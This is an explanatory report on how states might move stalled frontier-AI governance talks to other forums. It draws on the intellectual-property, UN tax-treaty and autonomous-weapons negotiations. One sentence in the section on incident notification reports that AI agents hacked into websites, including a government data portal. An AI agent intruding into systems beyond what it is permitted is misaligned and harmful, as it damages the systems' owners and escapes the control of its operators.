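# Choosing a forum for frontier AI governance when multilateral talks stall

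## What moving a negotiation means, and why the question arises for frontier AI

States make international rules inside particular bodies, each with its own members, mandate and way of making decisions. When talks in one body produce nothing, governments that still want a result sometimes take the subject to another body, create a new one, or continue in a smaller group. Developing countries, for example, were dissatisfied with the terms of the TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on patents, copyright and related rights. After it came into force in the 1990s, they reopened the subject of intellectual property in bodies that dealt with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights.

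Governments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. Since 2023 they have discussed AI at the United Nations, at a series of summits and in bilateral talks, but none of these has produced binding rules for the most powerful systems.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. According to the Indian Express opinion column *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, China is the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability. Because the frontier advances, a rule for frontier AI also needs a test for which models count, such as a threshold of measured capability or computing power.

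A forum is a body or process in which states negotiate. Each forum has its own members, mandate and decision rule. The UN General Assembly, with 193 members, is one forum, and a standing dialogue between two governments is another.

The mandate is the decision that sets what a forum may negotiate, by when, and in what form. For example, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is tasked with facilitating "open, transparent and inclusive discussions", according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* (2025). A mandate to facilitate discussions does not give a forum authority to write rules.

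Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects. A reluctant government can therefore let a text through by staying silent, without supporting it. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, uses this rule. Any single country can therefore block an agreement there, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported.

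A regime is the set of principles, rules and institutions that states have accepted for one subject. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions on one subject, with none in charge of the others. Climate change has a regime complex. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the UN climate convention, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Green Climate Fund and the G20 among its parts. Trade, by contrast, has a central institution, the World Trade Organization. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) concluded that AI governance resembled climate governance, because many organisations had launched initiatives and none had become the core regulator.

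A regime complex makes it easier to move a negotiation, because a dissatisfied government already has other forums to turn to. The Carnegie paper treats this as both an advantage and a danger. Governments can match a forum's membership to the problem and use non-binding agreements where a treaty is out of reach. But they can also set up alternative bodies that undermine the original ones, and the paper cites the governance of cyberspace as a warning of how far discord among major powers can fragment a field.

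### Four kinds of move in one invented case

Suppose sixty states belong to a Network Safety Conference, which decides by consensus. For two years they have negotiated a rule that would require a government to warn others when an AI system run from its territory breaks into computers abroad. One member, Norvia, wants the rule, but another, Estria, objects every time.

**Forum shopping** means choosing where to bring a particular dispute to get the best available result. Suppose an AI agent operated from Estria disables a Norvian port. Norvia could bring a complaint to a trade tribunal, a telecommunications agency or a regional court, and it chooses the court because earlier judgments there favoured the injured side. This choice does not move the negotiation over the general rule to another forum.

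**Forum shifting.** Norvia now takes the draft rule to a different body, an existing union of network regulators that decides by a two-thirds vote. Estria is a member there too, but its objection alone can no longer block the draft. Norvia has kept the subject and the draft but changed the forum to get a different outcome.

**Regime shifting** is a form of forum shifting in which the new forum belongs to another regime, with different principles and experts. For example, Norvia might take the matter to a world health body whose members already accept a duty to report disease outbreaks quickly. Delegates there consider early warning ordinary good conduct, and Norvia argues that a runaway agent resembles an outbreak. The body may issue only a recommendation, but Norvia can take it back to the Conference and present it as accepted practice, so that Estria has to argue against a principle it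 has endorsed elsewhere. Legal scholars developed the term to describe the campaign over TRIPS, which led to some new treaties, as well as declarations, recommendations and new interpretations of existing agreements.

**Competitive regime creation.** Finally, Norvia and twenty allies set up a Network Warning Organisation to challenge the Conference's rules. It has its own charter, secretariat and definition of an incident. If Estria stays outside, two standards exist side by side, and other governments have to decide which to follow.

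Real cases are harder to classify because the labels depend partly on purpose. China's proposed world AI cooperation organisation, for example, could be competitive regime creation or a supplement to the UN's work, depending on whether its members used it to displace rules made elsewhere.

### From mandate to binding treaty

A new forum changes the law only once governments have used it to make law. A multilateral treaty usually goes through six steps.

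| Step | What happens | Whom the treaty's terms bind afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | States authorise a forum to negotiate and fix the subject, the deadline and the form of the result | Nobody |
| Draft | A chair, a secretariat or a group of states writes a text, and delegations amend it | Nobody |
| Adoption | The negotiating states settle the final wording, by agreement or by vote | Nobody |
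| Signature | A representative signs, which usually signals that the government intends to ratify | Normally nobody yet, though a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime |
| Ratification | A state formally consents to the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament | That state, once the treaty is in force |
| Entry into force | The treaty meets its own starting condition, commonly a set number of ratifications | Every state that has consented |

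Some treaties let signature alone express consent, and states that join later usually do so by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

Adoption is the step that outsiders most often mistake for the end of the process. Under Article 9 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies these procedures, all the states drawing up a text must consent to its adoption. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. A vote can therefore settle the wording over a minority's objections, but it cannot bind that minority to the treaty. Article 2, in the English text printed by Tractatenblad (1972), the Dutch treaty series, defines ratification as the act by which a state establishes "its consent to be bound by a treaty", and each state performs that act for itself.

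A UN vote in February 2026 shows why this matters for AI, although it did not concern a treaty. The General Assembly approved the forty members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. That is 98 per cent of the votes cast for or against. A treaty text with the same support would pass at any conference using the two-thirds rule, but it would not bind the United States unless Washington ratified it.

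The second vote came in late November, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, passed a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47 abstentions, while 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) gives 42 and lists China, India and Brazil among the supporters. Abstentions do not count as votes under UN practice, so the draft had 58 per cent of the vote. It would have failed at a treaty conference under the default rule, which would have required 91 of the 136 votes.

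Governments can also change the law without a new treaty. Tallberg and colleagues describe two other routes: states can reinterpret an existing rule so that it covers AI, or add provisions to an existing agreement, as they did in 2015 when they amended the 1968 Vienna convention on road traffic to deal with automated vehicles. An amendment still needs a mandate and, usually, consent. A declaration or a voluntary standard needs no ratification, but it has no legal force. Whether a government can accept that depends on what it wants from the agreement.

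### What governments might negotiate

"AI governance" is too broad a subject for a mandate. The Russian draft of November deals with non-military uses of AI in development and with support for existing UN bodies, so a government worried about the most capable models would find little in it to negotiate. Goldberg observes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that the developed and developing worlds perceive the risks very differently. For frontier AI, four subjects are specific enough to negotiate.

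**Incident notification** means that one government promptly warns another when something has gone wrong. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents and a dialogue that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). OpenAI's acknowledgement that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, illustrates the need for notification. If agents from one power reached sensitive infrastructure in the other, the first government would have to persuade the second that it had not ordered an attack.

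The obligation can be small, but its drafters still have to decide what triggers a call and who answers it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

**Shared testing standards** would commit governments to test new models for the same dangerous capabilities by comparable methods, ideally before release. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Washington expected to exchange best practices with Beijing on evaluating and testing advanced models. That would fall well short of a standard, which would require both sides to agree on which results count as alarming, and perhaps on whether to accept each other's tests.

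**Reporting duties** oblige companies or governments to report things such as large training runs, test results or serious failures, either on a schedule or at a fixed trigger. The Indian Express columnist proposes mandatory cross-border reporting of incidents. Reporting duties differ from a hotline, which officials can run by themselves, mainly because they fall on private firms and so usually need domestic law behind them.

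**Limits with verification** would cap or forbid something, such as the computing power used in training or the release of models above a certain capability, and let other parties check compliance. The same column suggests a system like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would cover only the most capable models and rely on monitoring computing power. Such limits are by far the most demanding of the four subjects, since states would have to accept both a restraint and outside scrutiny of it. In November, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

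A government can pursue one of these subjects without the others, and a forum that suits a hotline may be useless for inspections. The United States, for example, has accepted an incident channel while opposing international regulation.

### Stalled talks and talks that never had a mandate

In December 2026 no global forum has a mandate to negotiate binding rules on frontier AI. The United States rejects centralised international control, as Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September. In November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). Meanwhile, several rival forums have appeared, including the UN dialogue, the AI summits, the US–China channel and China's proposed organisation.

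The word "stall", often used for this situation, is only partly right. Talks stall when states have the authority to agree on something but cannot. UN discussions on cyber security stalled in 2016–17, when a group of governmental experts deadlocked over self-defence and the law of armed conflict. The General Assembly responded in 2018 by creating two parallel groups, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. By then the experts had already agreed on eleven voluntary norms, and everyone knew which questions had divided them, so there was an existing negotiation to move.

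The UN never got that far on frontier AI, and the drafting history of its 2025 resolution shows roughly where the attempt ended. A draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated in June asked the Assembly's president to appoint two co-facilitators to lead consultations on a further resolution on AI governance, not a treaty. The fourth revision, dated 17 July, dropped that request, as recorded in CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The Assembly adopted the final text, UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August.

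A scientific panel and an annual dialogue survived. The panel's yearly report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025). The dialogue produces summaries that feed into consultations on common priorities. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke (2026) says states could start work on a legal instrument when they review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement behind both bodies. He expects that review between October 2027 and August 2028, and notes that states could also use it to close both bodies.

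The distinction between refusing a mandate and blocking a treaty has practical consequences, although one could argue that the first is an early form of the second, and the vanished request of July 2025 gives that view some support. A ministry that leaves a stalled negotiation takes a draft, a record of positions and some knowledge of which clause failed. On frontier AI, it would bring general statements of principle to the new forum and would have to guess which specific duties Washington or Beijing might accept. It would also need a fresh mandate from the new forum's members. In a universal body, that means persuading many of the governments that declined to grant one in 2025, while a small group can authorise itself, as the United States and China did for their incident channel.

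## How a change of forum changes control of the agenda

Agenda control is the power to decide what a forum discusses, whose draft delegates start from, and the order in which they make decisions. When a negotiation moves to a new forum, the states that opposed a proposal usually still oppose it. The result may differ, however, because some of them have no seat there, have lost their veto, or would face worse consequences for refusing.

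### Seven states and one rule

An invented example shows how large these effects can be. Seven states negotiate a single rule whose strictness can be any number from 0 upwards, where 0 means no rule. They prefer strictness levels of 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and each state is named after the level it prefers. A state accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its preference as 0 is, so the strictest rule it accepts is twice its preference. State 3, for example, accepts anything up to 6, because 0 and 6 are both three steps from 3.

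| | State 1 | State 3 | State 5 | State 6 | State 7 | State 8 | State 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule it accepts | 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Accepts a rule of 8? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

State 8 writes the proposal and wants a rule of 8. Under consensus it gets at most 2, because State 1 refuses anything stricter, even though the other six would all accept 6. If five votes out of seven are enough, State 8 gets its 8 over the objections of States 1 and 3. It can also leave those two out and form a club with the other four, which then adopts 8 unanimously.

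The vote and the club may bind the same five states, since States 1 and 3 can decline to ratify a treaty adopted over their objections. But a text adopted by vote carries the authority of the whole body, and the two opponents have had a chance to influence it. Either way, the rule binds only the states that accept it, so if State 1 hosts most of the regulated activity, a rule of 8 may achieve less than a universal rule of 2.

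The example simplifies negotiation by putting all disagreement on one scale and assuming that every state knows the others' preferences. It also assumes that State 8 makes a single offer that nobody can amend, that no state can pay another for its vote, and that failure leaves things as they were. Real delegations amend proposals constantly. If the states in the example could do so and a simple majority decided, the result would settle at 6, the preference of the middle state, because at least four of the seven prefer 6 to any given alternative. The model shows which way a change of forum pushes the result, but it cannot forecast the text of a treaty.

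### The ways a new forum changes the result

A government can move talks to a club that leaves out the states whose refusal would hold the others back. It can also gain by enlarging the membership, if the newcomers share its view and each has a vote. Besides having no vote, an excluded state cannot propose wording, trade favours or organise resistance in the negotiations.

The decision rule determines whose consent is decisive. Under consensus, State 1's consent is decisive and the ceiling is 2. If six votes are needed, State 3's consent is decisive and the ceiling rises to 6. If five are needed, State 5's consent is decisive and the ceiling is 10. State 8 could then pass a rule of 10, and stops at 8 only because it prefers 8.

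**The draft and the chair** matter even when the members and the voting rule stay the same. Suppose the seven states still need five votes, but State 5 writes the draft and proposes a rule of 5. Six states accept it, and the result is three points lower than State 8's draft would have produced. A chair has related powers, such as deciding which of two competing drafts becomes the working text, or when to declare that the search for consensus has failed.

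A change of forum can change a country's preferences by changing which ministries and experts represent it. The same country may send patent officials to one forum, trade negotiators to another and doctors to a third, and each group defines the problem differently. A government may look like State 3 when its health ministry represents it and like State 7 when its trade ministry does.

**Linking a rule to other issues** lets states offer something in return for consent. State 3 is three steps from its preference with no rule and five steps away with a rule of 8, so accepting the rule leaves it 2 steps worse off. State 1 would be 6 steps worse off. If a wider deal gives each of them a benefit worth 3 steps, State 3 ends up better off and signs, while State 1 still refuses.

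**A better outside option** works by making refusal worse for the other states. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber called this "go-it-alone power" in *Ruling the World* (2000). Some states can gain by acting without the others, and when they act, they remove the status quo that the others would have preferred to keep. Suppose the club of five adopts its rule of 8 and each outsider then loses 3 points, perhaps through lost trade. State 3 is 6 points worse off than its ideal outside the club and 5 points worse off inside it, so it joins. It joins voluntarily but ends up worse off than before the club existed, when it was only 3 points from its ideal. Gruber therefore warned against treating accession as proof that an agreement benefits every state that joins.

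### How intellectual property moved from WIPO to the GATT

For about a century from the late 1800s, states made the international rules on patents and copyright under the Paris and Berne Conventions. Members met every decade or two to revise the conventions, later under the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. Few states belonged before the Second World War. Decolonisation then changed the balance among members, as dozens of newly independent countries joined, each with one vote (Yu 2020, *The Second Transformation of the International Intellectual Property Regime*).

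Developing countries used their numbers to seek a revision of the Paris Convention. They wanted the convention to fit national laws that restricted patents and to allow compulsory licensing of medicines, in which a government authorises production without the patent holder's consent. Developed countries came to the talks to prevent any weakening of the patent system and ended up demanding stronger protection. Sell (2010) reports in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* that the two sides had reached a stalemate by 1985.

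The existing conventions were also weak on enforcement. They allowed a state to take another to the International Court of Justice, but no state ever did. Governments that thought a neighbour was tolerating piracy could wait for the next revision conference or apply pressure themselves.

The United States and its allies therefore took the subject to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which later became the World Trade Organization (WTO). The choice was far from obvious, because the GATT existed to remove barriers to trade, while a patent creates a temporary monopoly. Makers of branded luxury goods had tried to get a code against counterfeits there in 1979 but failed because they raised it late and without consensus.

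Sell explains the later success mainly by changes inside the United States. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 let the president retaliate against foreign trade practices. In 1984 Congress extended it to countries that protected intellectual property inadequately, and made adequate protection a condition for the lower tariffs that the United States granted to developing countries. American embassies had once handled companies' complaints case by case, but after 1981 companies went to the Office of the US Trade Representative. A former lawyer there argued that trade officials should lead the talks with foreign governments because they had more power than intellectual property administrators to change policy.

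American companies at first disagreed on where to negotiate. Drug and agricultural chemical firms wanted a multilateral agreement because they needed other countries to pass new patent laws. Film, music and book companies mostly wanted enforcement of existing laws and feared that negotiators would bargain their interests away in a large trade deal. They accepted the GATT only on condition that Washington kept Section 301.

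In 1986 the trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, told the heads of Pfizer and IBM that the European, Japanese and Canadian governments were under no pressure from their own industries, and that there would be no deal without those governments. The two men recruited other chief executives, and thirteen large companies formed a committee to promote the agreement.

Linking intellectual property to trade gave governments more to lose by refusing. At WIPO, a government could vote against stronger patents without losing anything else. In the Uruguay Round, the GATT negotiations that began in 1986, intellectual property was part of a package with farm goods, textiles and many other subjects, and a government could not join the new trade organisation without accepting that part. Meanwhile, the United States threatened or imposed sanctions on individual countries. A 1988 law required its trade representative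 to list the worst offenders each year and act against them on a fixed timetable. India and Brazil were less exposed than most because they had well-developed policies of their own, and they opposed the American approach on principle.

The GATT normally decided by consensus, so every state kept its veto after the move. In the seven-state example, State 1 could still refuse, but the United States and its allies had made refusing worse for it and offered something in exchange for consent.

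The result was TRIPS, which governments adopted at Marrakesh in April 1994. It sets minimum standards for eight categories of rights, from copyright to trade secrets, and imposes detailed enforcement duties. All but the least developed members had to comply by 2005. Sell describes large transfers of income from developing countries to companies in rich countries.

Dispute settlement made these duties enforceable. A WTO member can bring a complaint under TRIPS without the other side's agreement, and a government that loses and does not comply may face trade sanctions. Sell compares the arrangement to Section 301 on a world scale. Dispute settlement also moved the interpretation of intellectual property law to trade panels, and Yu cites the legal scholar Rochelle Dreyfuss, who criticises two of their rulings for giving too little weight to public welfare. Rich countries brought most of the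 early cases. Brazil, China and India later learned to use the system, but poorer countries seldom use it, partly because litigation is expensive.

### How developing countries reopened the subject

Developing countries had little chance of rewriting TRIPS at the WTO, where members also decide by consensus. They and allied non-governmental organisations instead took some intellectual property issues to four other regimes, whose mandates and participants suited them better.

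| Regime | Where the talks took place | The question as delegates framed it there |
|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity | Conference of the Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity | Who may profit from a country's genetic resources? |
| Plant genetic resources | Food and Agriculture Organization and its commission on genetic resources | Will farmers and breeders keep access to seeds? |
| Public health | World Health Organization | Do patents keep medicines out of reach? |
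| Human rights | UN Commission on Human Rights and its Sub-Commission | Do patent rules conflict with rights to health and food? |

The GATT talks had been about how to stop piracy. These forums had other goals that a patent might obstruct, and the patent's defenders had to justify it.

The legal results varied. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture (2001) created a shared pool of crop material and bars recipients from claiming rights that restrict access to the material in the form they received it. The human rights bodies could only pass resolutions. But governments took some of the arguments back to the WTO, whose members declared at Doha in November 2001 that TRIPS should not prevent them from protecting public health. They later agreed an amendment, which took effect in 2017, to help countries without drug factories import medicines made under compulsory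 licence. It is hard to say how much of this came from the work in other forums, because the AIDS epidemic and a public campaign over drug prices also put pressure on governments to make these changes.

*Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (Helfer, 2009) connects this strategy with "chessboard politics", meaning that a move in one institution alters the positions in others. From the mid-2000s, rich countries also negotiated smaller trade and investment agreements, along with the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, among governments that already largely agreed. Many of the investment agreements let companies sue governments directly, and Philip Morris used such provisions to challenge tobacco controls in Uruguay and Australia. Yu doubts the legitimacy of standards negotiated without most developing countries.

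In *Global Business Regulation* (2000), John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos distinguished three forms of forum shifting. A state can move an agenda from one organisation to another, pursue it in several at once, or leave an organisation. The transfer of patent negotiations from WIPO to the GATT is an example of the first. Developing countries pursued their agenda in several organisations at once, and so did the United States when it pressed countries bilaterally under Section 301 while negotiating in Geneva. A state that leaves a forum can withhold money, legitimacy or compliance from it, as the United States has recently done in negotiations on tax.

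### International tax, a move made by votes

Rich countries have long taken the lead in writing international tax rules, lately through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. In taz's *Juristin über UN-Steuerverhandlungen*, Lyla Latif, a tax lawyer who teaches at the University of Nairobi, traces the present rules to League of Nations talks in the 1920s, when most of today's developing countries were colonies. Those rules favored taxing a company where it is resident over taxing it where it does business. The OECD kept that emphasis in the model treaty it developed in the 1960s.

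African governments wanted a forum where they had votes. In December 2022 Nigeria, on behalf of the African Group, proposed a General Assembly resolution that committed states to begin discussing a UN instrument on tax cooperation. The African Group then won a series of votes that turned this discussion into a treaty negotiation.

In November 2023, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee passed a draft resolution by 125 votes to 48, according to the United Nations, and rejected a British amendment by 107 votes to 55, according to VATupdate. The full Assembly adopted the resolution, *Promotion of inclusive and effective international tax cooperation at the United Nations* (UN General Assembly, 2023), that December. The resolution led to a new committee to write terms of reference for a tax convention. That committee approved the terms in August 2024, with the United States voting against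 and the European Union's members abstaining, according to EY's *UN Ad Hoc Committee advances Terms of Reference for a Framework Convention* (2024). The Assembly's final vote also created the body now drafting the treaty, according to Orbitax's *UN General Assembly Approves Terms of Reference and Negotiating Committee*.

| Date | Body | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
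| November 2023 | Second Committee | Prepare terms of reference | 125 | 48 | 9 |
| 22 December 2023 | General Assembly | Prepare terms of reference | 111 | 46 | 10 |
| 16 August 2024 | Ad hoc committee | Approve the terms | 110 | 8 | 44 |
| November 2024 | Second Committee | Adopt the terms | 125 | 9 | 46 |
| 24 December 2024 | General Assembly | Adopt the terms and start negotiations | 119 | 9 | 43 |

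Between the two Assembly votes, opposition fell from 46 states to 9, but support rose by only eight. Most of the change was from opposition to abstention. The United Nations lists the nine opponents in the Second Committee in November 2024 as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The negotiating committee first met in February 2025, and the American delegation walked out on the first day, saying that the convention's goals were inconsistent with US priorities and that Washington would reject the outcome. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025) reports that the remaining delegates spent much of the week on the decision rule. France, speaking for several European countries, proposed that the committee decide by consensus. Ghana replied that this would leave developing countries on the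 periphery and called for a vote. The French side lost by 98 to 42, with 10 abstentions.

The rule the committee adopted requires delegates to exhaust every effort to reach consensus before voting. If the chair reports, on the advice of the committee's elected officers, that these efforts have failed, delegates can decide matters of substance in a protocol by a two-thirds majority. For the main convention, the decision refers to the Assembly's ordinary rule for committees, which is a simple majority. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected that a simple majority was too low a bar for rules that need broad implementation, and Japan dissociated itself from the decision.

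The African Group thus had the subject, the forum and a voting rule that suited it, but it did not control the draft. According to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026), European and African delegates had each circulated a text for the protocol on cross-border services by August 2026. The co-lead, the official in charge of that part of the talks, replaced both with her own because neither had enough support. She also reminded delegates that a majority would decide if they could not agree. Some Europeans responded by asking for optional provisions, which would let a country decline terms it could no longer block.

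The sides still disagree on substance. OECD countries want the convention to recognise existing arrangements for exchanging tax information, but African countries refuse because many of them had no part in writing those arrangements. Many OECD members want binding arbitration to be available for tax disputes, while the African Group opposes it even as an option. Pinner's *Africa Wants Majority Voting For Future UN Tax Pact Decisions* (2026) reports that the group also wants the convention's future parties to decide by simple majority. Africa Confidential's *African negotiators claim ground in global tax battle* (2026) describes the August round as an important procedural gain for African negotiators, but without a breakthrough on substance.

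According to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, the sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December, and a revised draft of the convention appeared two weeks before it opened. The draft dropped the definition of illicit financial flows, and the African Group asked for it to be restored. On the second day, Kenya presented a new African proposal on how countries should share the right to tax, while Pakistan complained that the revised text granted no such right. These details come from Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a running account by a group that campaigns for the treaty. Domani's *L’Africa vuol far pagare più tasse alle multinazionali, ma l’Unione europea frena* describes the European Union as slowing the talks, and the United States, Britain and Japan as opposed to the agreement.

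According to Valori's *Una Cop sulla cooperazione fiscale?*, three more sessions are due in the first half of 2027, with a vote in September. Adoption needs a simple majority, which the countries of the global South can supply. Each state will then decide whether to ratify, and Valori reports that some experts fear a "tax jungle" in which Southern and Northern countries apply different rules.

### Whom shifting favours

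In *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti and the political scientist George Downs argued that the fragmentation of international law serves powerful states. In their account, these states prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, because narrow agreements make it harder for weaker states to trade support across issues and build coalitions. Powerful states also avoid creating independent courts and secretariats, and when a forum becomes too responsive to weaker states, they move to another or create a new one.

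The departure from WIPO fits the last of these claims closely. Rich countries left as the growing membership reduced their influence, and later turned to smaller agreements when the WTO had become less convenient. Their choice of the Uruguay Round in 1986 fits less well, because it was among the broadest negotiations ever held and produced a compulsory dispute system that Brazil and China have since used. The United States accepted the broad agenda because it had more to trade than its opponents, and the dispute system because it expected to be the one bringing complaints.

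Power alone was not enough either. Sell points out that the United States already had its enormous market when it failed to get a counterfeiting code in 1979 and during the fruitless talks at WIPO. It succeeded after Congress tied market access to intellectual property protection and companies helped win over Europe, Japan and Canada. Benvenisti and Downs could reply that only a powerful state has such a market to use.

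Weaker states can change forums too, as developing countries did after 1994. They gained a treaty on seeds, much language supporting their positions and some relief on medicines. But the core obligations of TRIPS stayed in place, backed by trade sanctions, and most of the texts from the four other regimes had no comparable enforcement.

The tax case refutes the idea that only powerful states can shift forums. A coalition of mostly poorer states moved a major economic subject out of a forum that rich states dominated, over the recorded opposition of the United States, Britain and Japan. The coalition moved it to a universal body with a broad mandate, the kind of forum Benvenisti and Downs would expect weaker states to prefer, so their explanation of why powerful states like narrow forums remains largely intact.

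It is still unclear whether the move will change what multinational companies pay. In the seven-state example, outsiders joined the club when staying out hurt them enough, and the tax majority has no obvious way to make staying out that harmful for the United States. Countries have some leverage because they can tax digital services under their own laws, but the United States has opened Section 301 investigations into such taxes. Section 301, which helped bring intellectual property into the GATT, could therefore also be used against states that act on the UN's tax rules.

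A majority trying to move frontier AI in the same way would start from a weaker position. The Russian draft on AI received 79 votes in November 2026, while the African Group's tax draft had received 125 in the same committee three years earlier.

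## Finding out why talks stalled and choosing the kind of move

The African Group got its tax negotiation because most states wanted one and needed only a forum where a majority could decide. Talks stall for other reasons too, and a new forum removes only some of them. A ministry therefore needs to know what is blocking its negotiation before it looks for another forum.

### Five causes of a stall

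In a forum that decides by consensus, a few holdouts can block a willing majority. The sign of this is that most delegations speak for a draft, or vote for similar language in another body, but the forum adopts something much weaker. The majority can get around the holdouts by moving the draft to a body that votes or by forming a club. It can also stay in the forum and offer the holdouts something on another issue, or let them opt out of the clause they dislike.

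From the conference floor, a refusal by a state whose compliance the agreement needs looks much the same as a refusal by one it can do without. A ministry can tell them apart by asking what the agreement would still achieve if the objectors never joined. If the answer is very little, moving the talks may produce a treaty without solving the problem. The objectors have to change their minds, perhaps because the text gets narrower, because other states offer or threaten something, or because a new government takes office. A new forum helps only if it gives them more to lose by refusing, as the GATT did for opponents of stronger patent rules.

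Talks sometimes stall because delegates lack the authority to negotiate. The founding decision shows this through verbs such as "discuss" or "consider" and through limits on what the body can produce. The easiest fix is a wider mandate from the parent body. Moving the talks to another forum makes sense if that body refuses and another would agree. However, the narrow mandate was often written by a government that did not want a treaty. If that government would object to a wider mandate in any forum, its opposition is the real reason the talks stalled.

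Unsettled facts or definitions can also hold up talks. Delegates may disagree about what they are regulating or how dangerous it is, and governments with no obvious interest in delay ask for more studies. Moving to a new forum doesn't remove this uncertainty, although a technical body may reduce it faster. Scientific assessments, joint tests and working definitions that states can revise later are usually better remedies than a new forum. Some governments claim to be uncertain to hide their opposition. They can be identified once the experts agree, because they raise a new objection when a government with real doubts would turn to the substance.

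Finally, a delegation can use up time by disputing procedure, such as the agenda, the speaking order or the rights of observers. It often drops the point once the meeting has lost most of its days. A forum with settled rules and a chair who can call a vote prevents this. Agreeing on procedure before the meeting opens also works and takes less effort. Recognizing the tactic doesn't explain the motive, so the ministry still has to find out why the delegation is using it.

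When talks stall for several reasons at once, it helps to ask which of those reasons would still prevent an agreement if the others disappeared.

### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Since 2013 governments have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and some other weapons.

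By 2021 a majority of the parties said they wanted curbs, according to The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing*. Their experts had already agreed on some principles, including one from 2018, also reported by The Seattle Times, that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. But the review conference of December 2021 only sent the subject back to the experts. The United States said it preferred a non-binding text, and Russia did not want to commit itself in advance. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, complained that some countries were abusing the consensus rule. Even so, the final declaration called the convention the right forum.

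Supporters of a treaty then used the UN General Assembly to show how much support they had. In November 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists Russia, India, Belarus, Mali and Niger as the opponents and China and Israel among those abstaining. Russia said the resolution was an attempt to undermine the convention's expert group.

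That resolution requested a report from the Secretary-General. In December 2024, the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a second resolution, which created an additional UN forum on the subject (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024). A third passed by 164 to 6 in December 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states in the First Committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Support barely changed in three years, although the request had grown from a report to a negotiation.

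The expert group also made progress. On 5 September 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, whose country was overseeing the talks, announced that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The group's report set out "elements for an instrument" but left open whether that instrument would be binding. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

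### The review conference of November 2026

The parties hold a review conference every five years, and treaty supporters wanted this one to open negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed this. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked for a one-year mandate to conclude a protocol.

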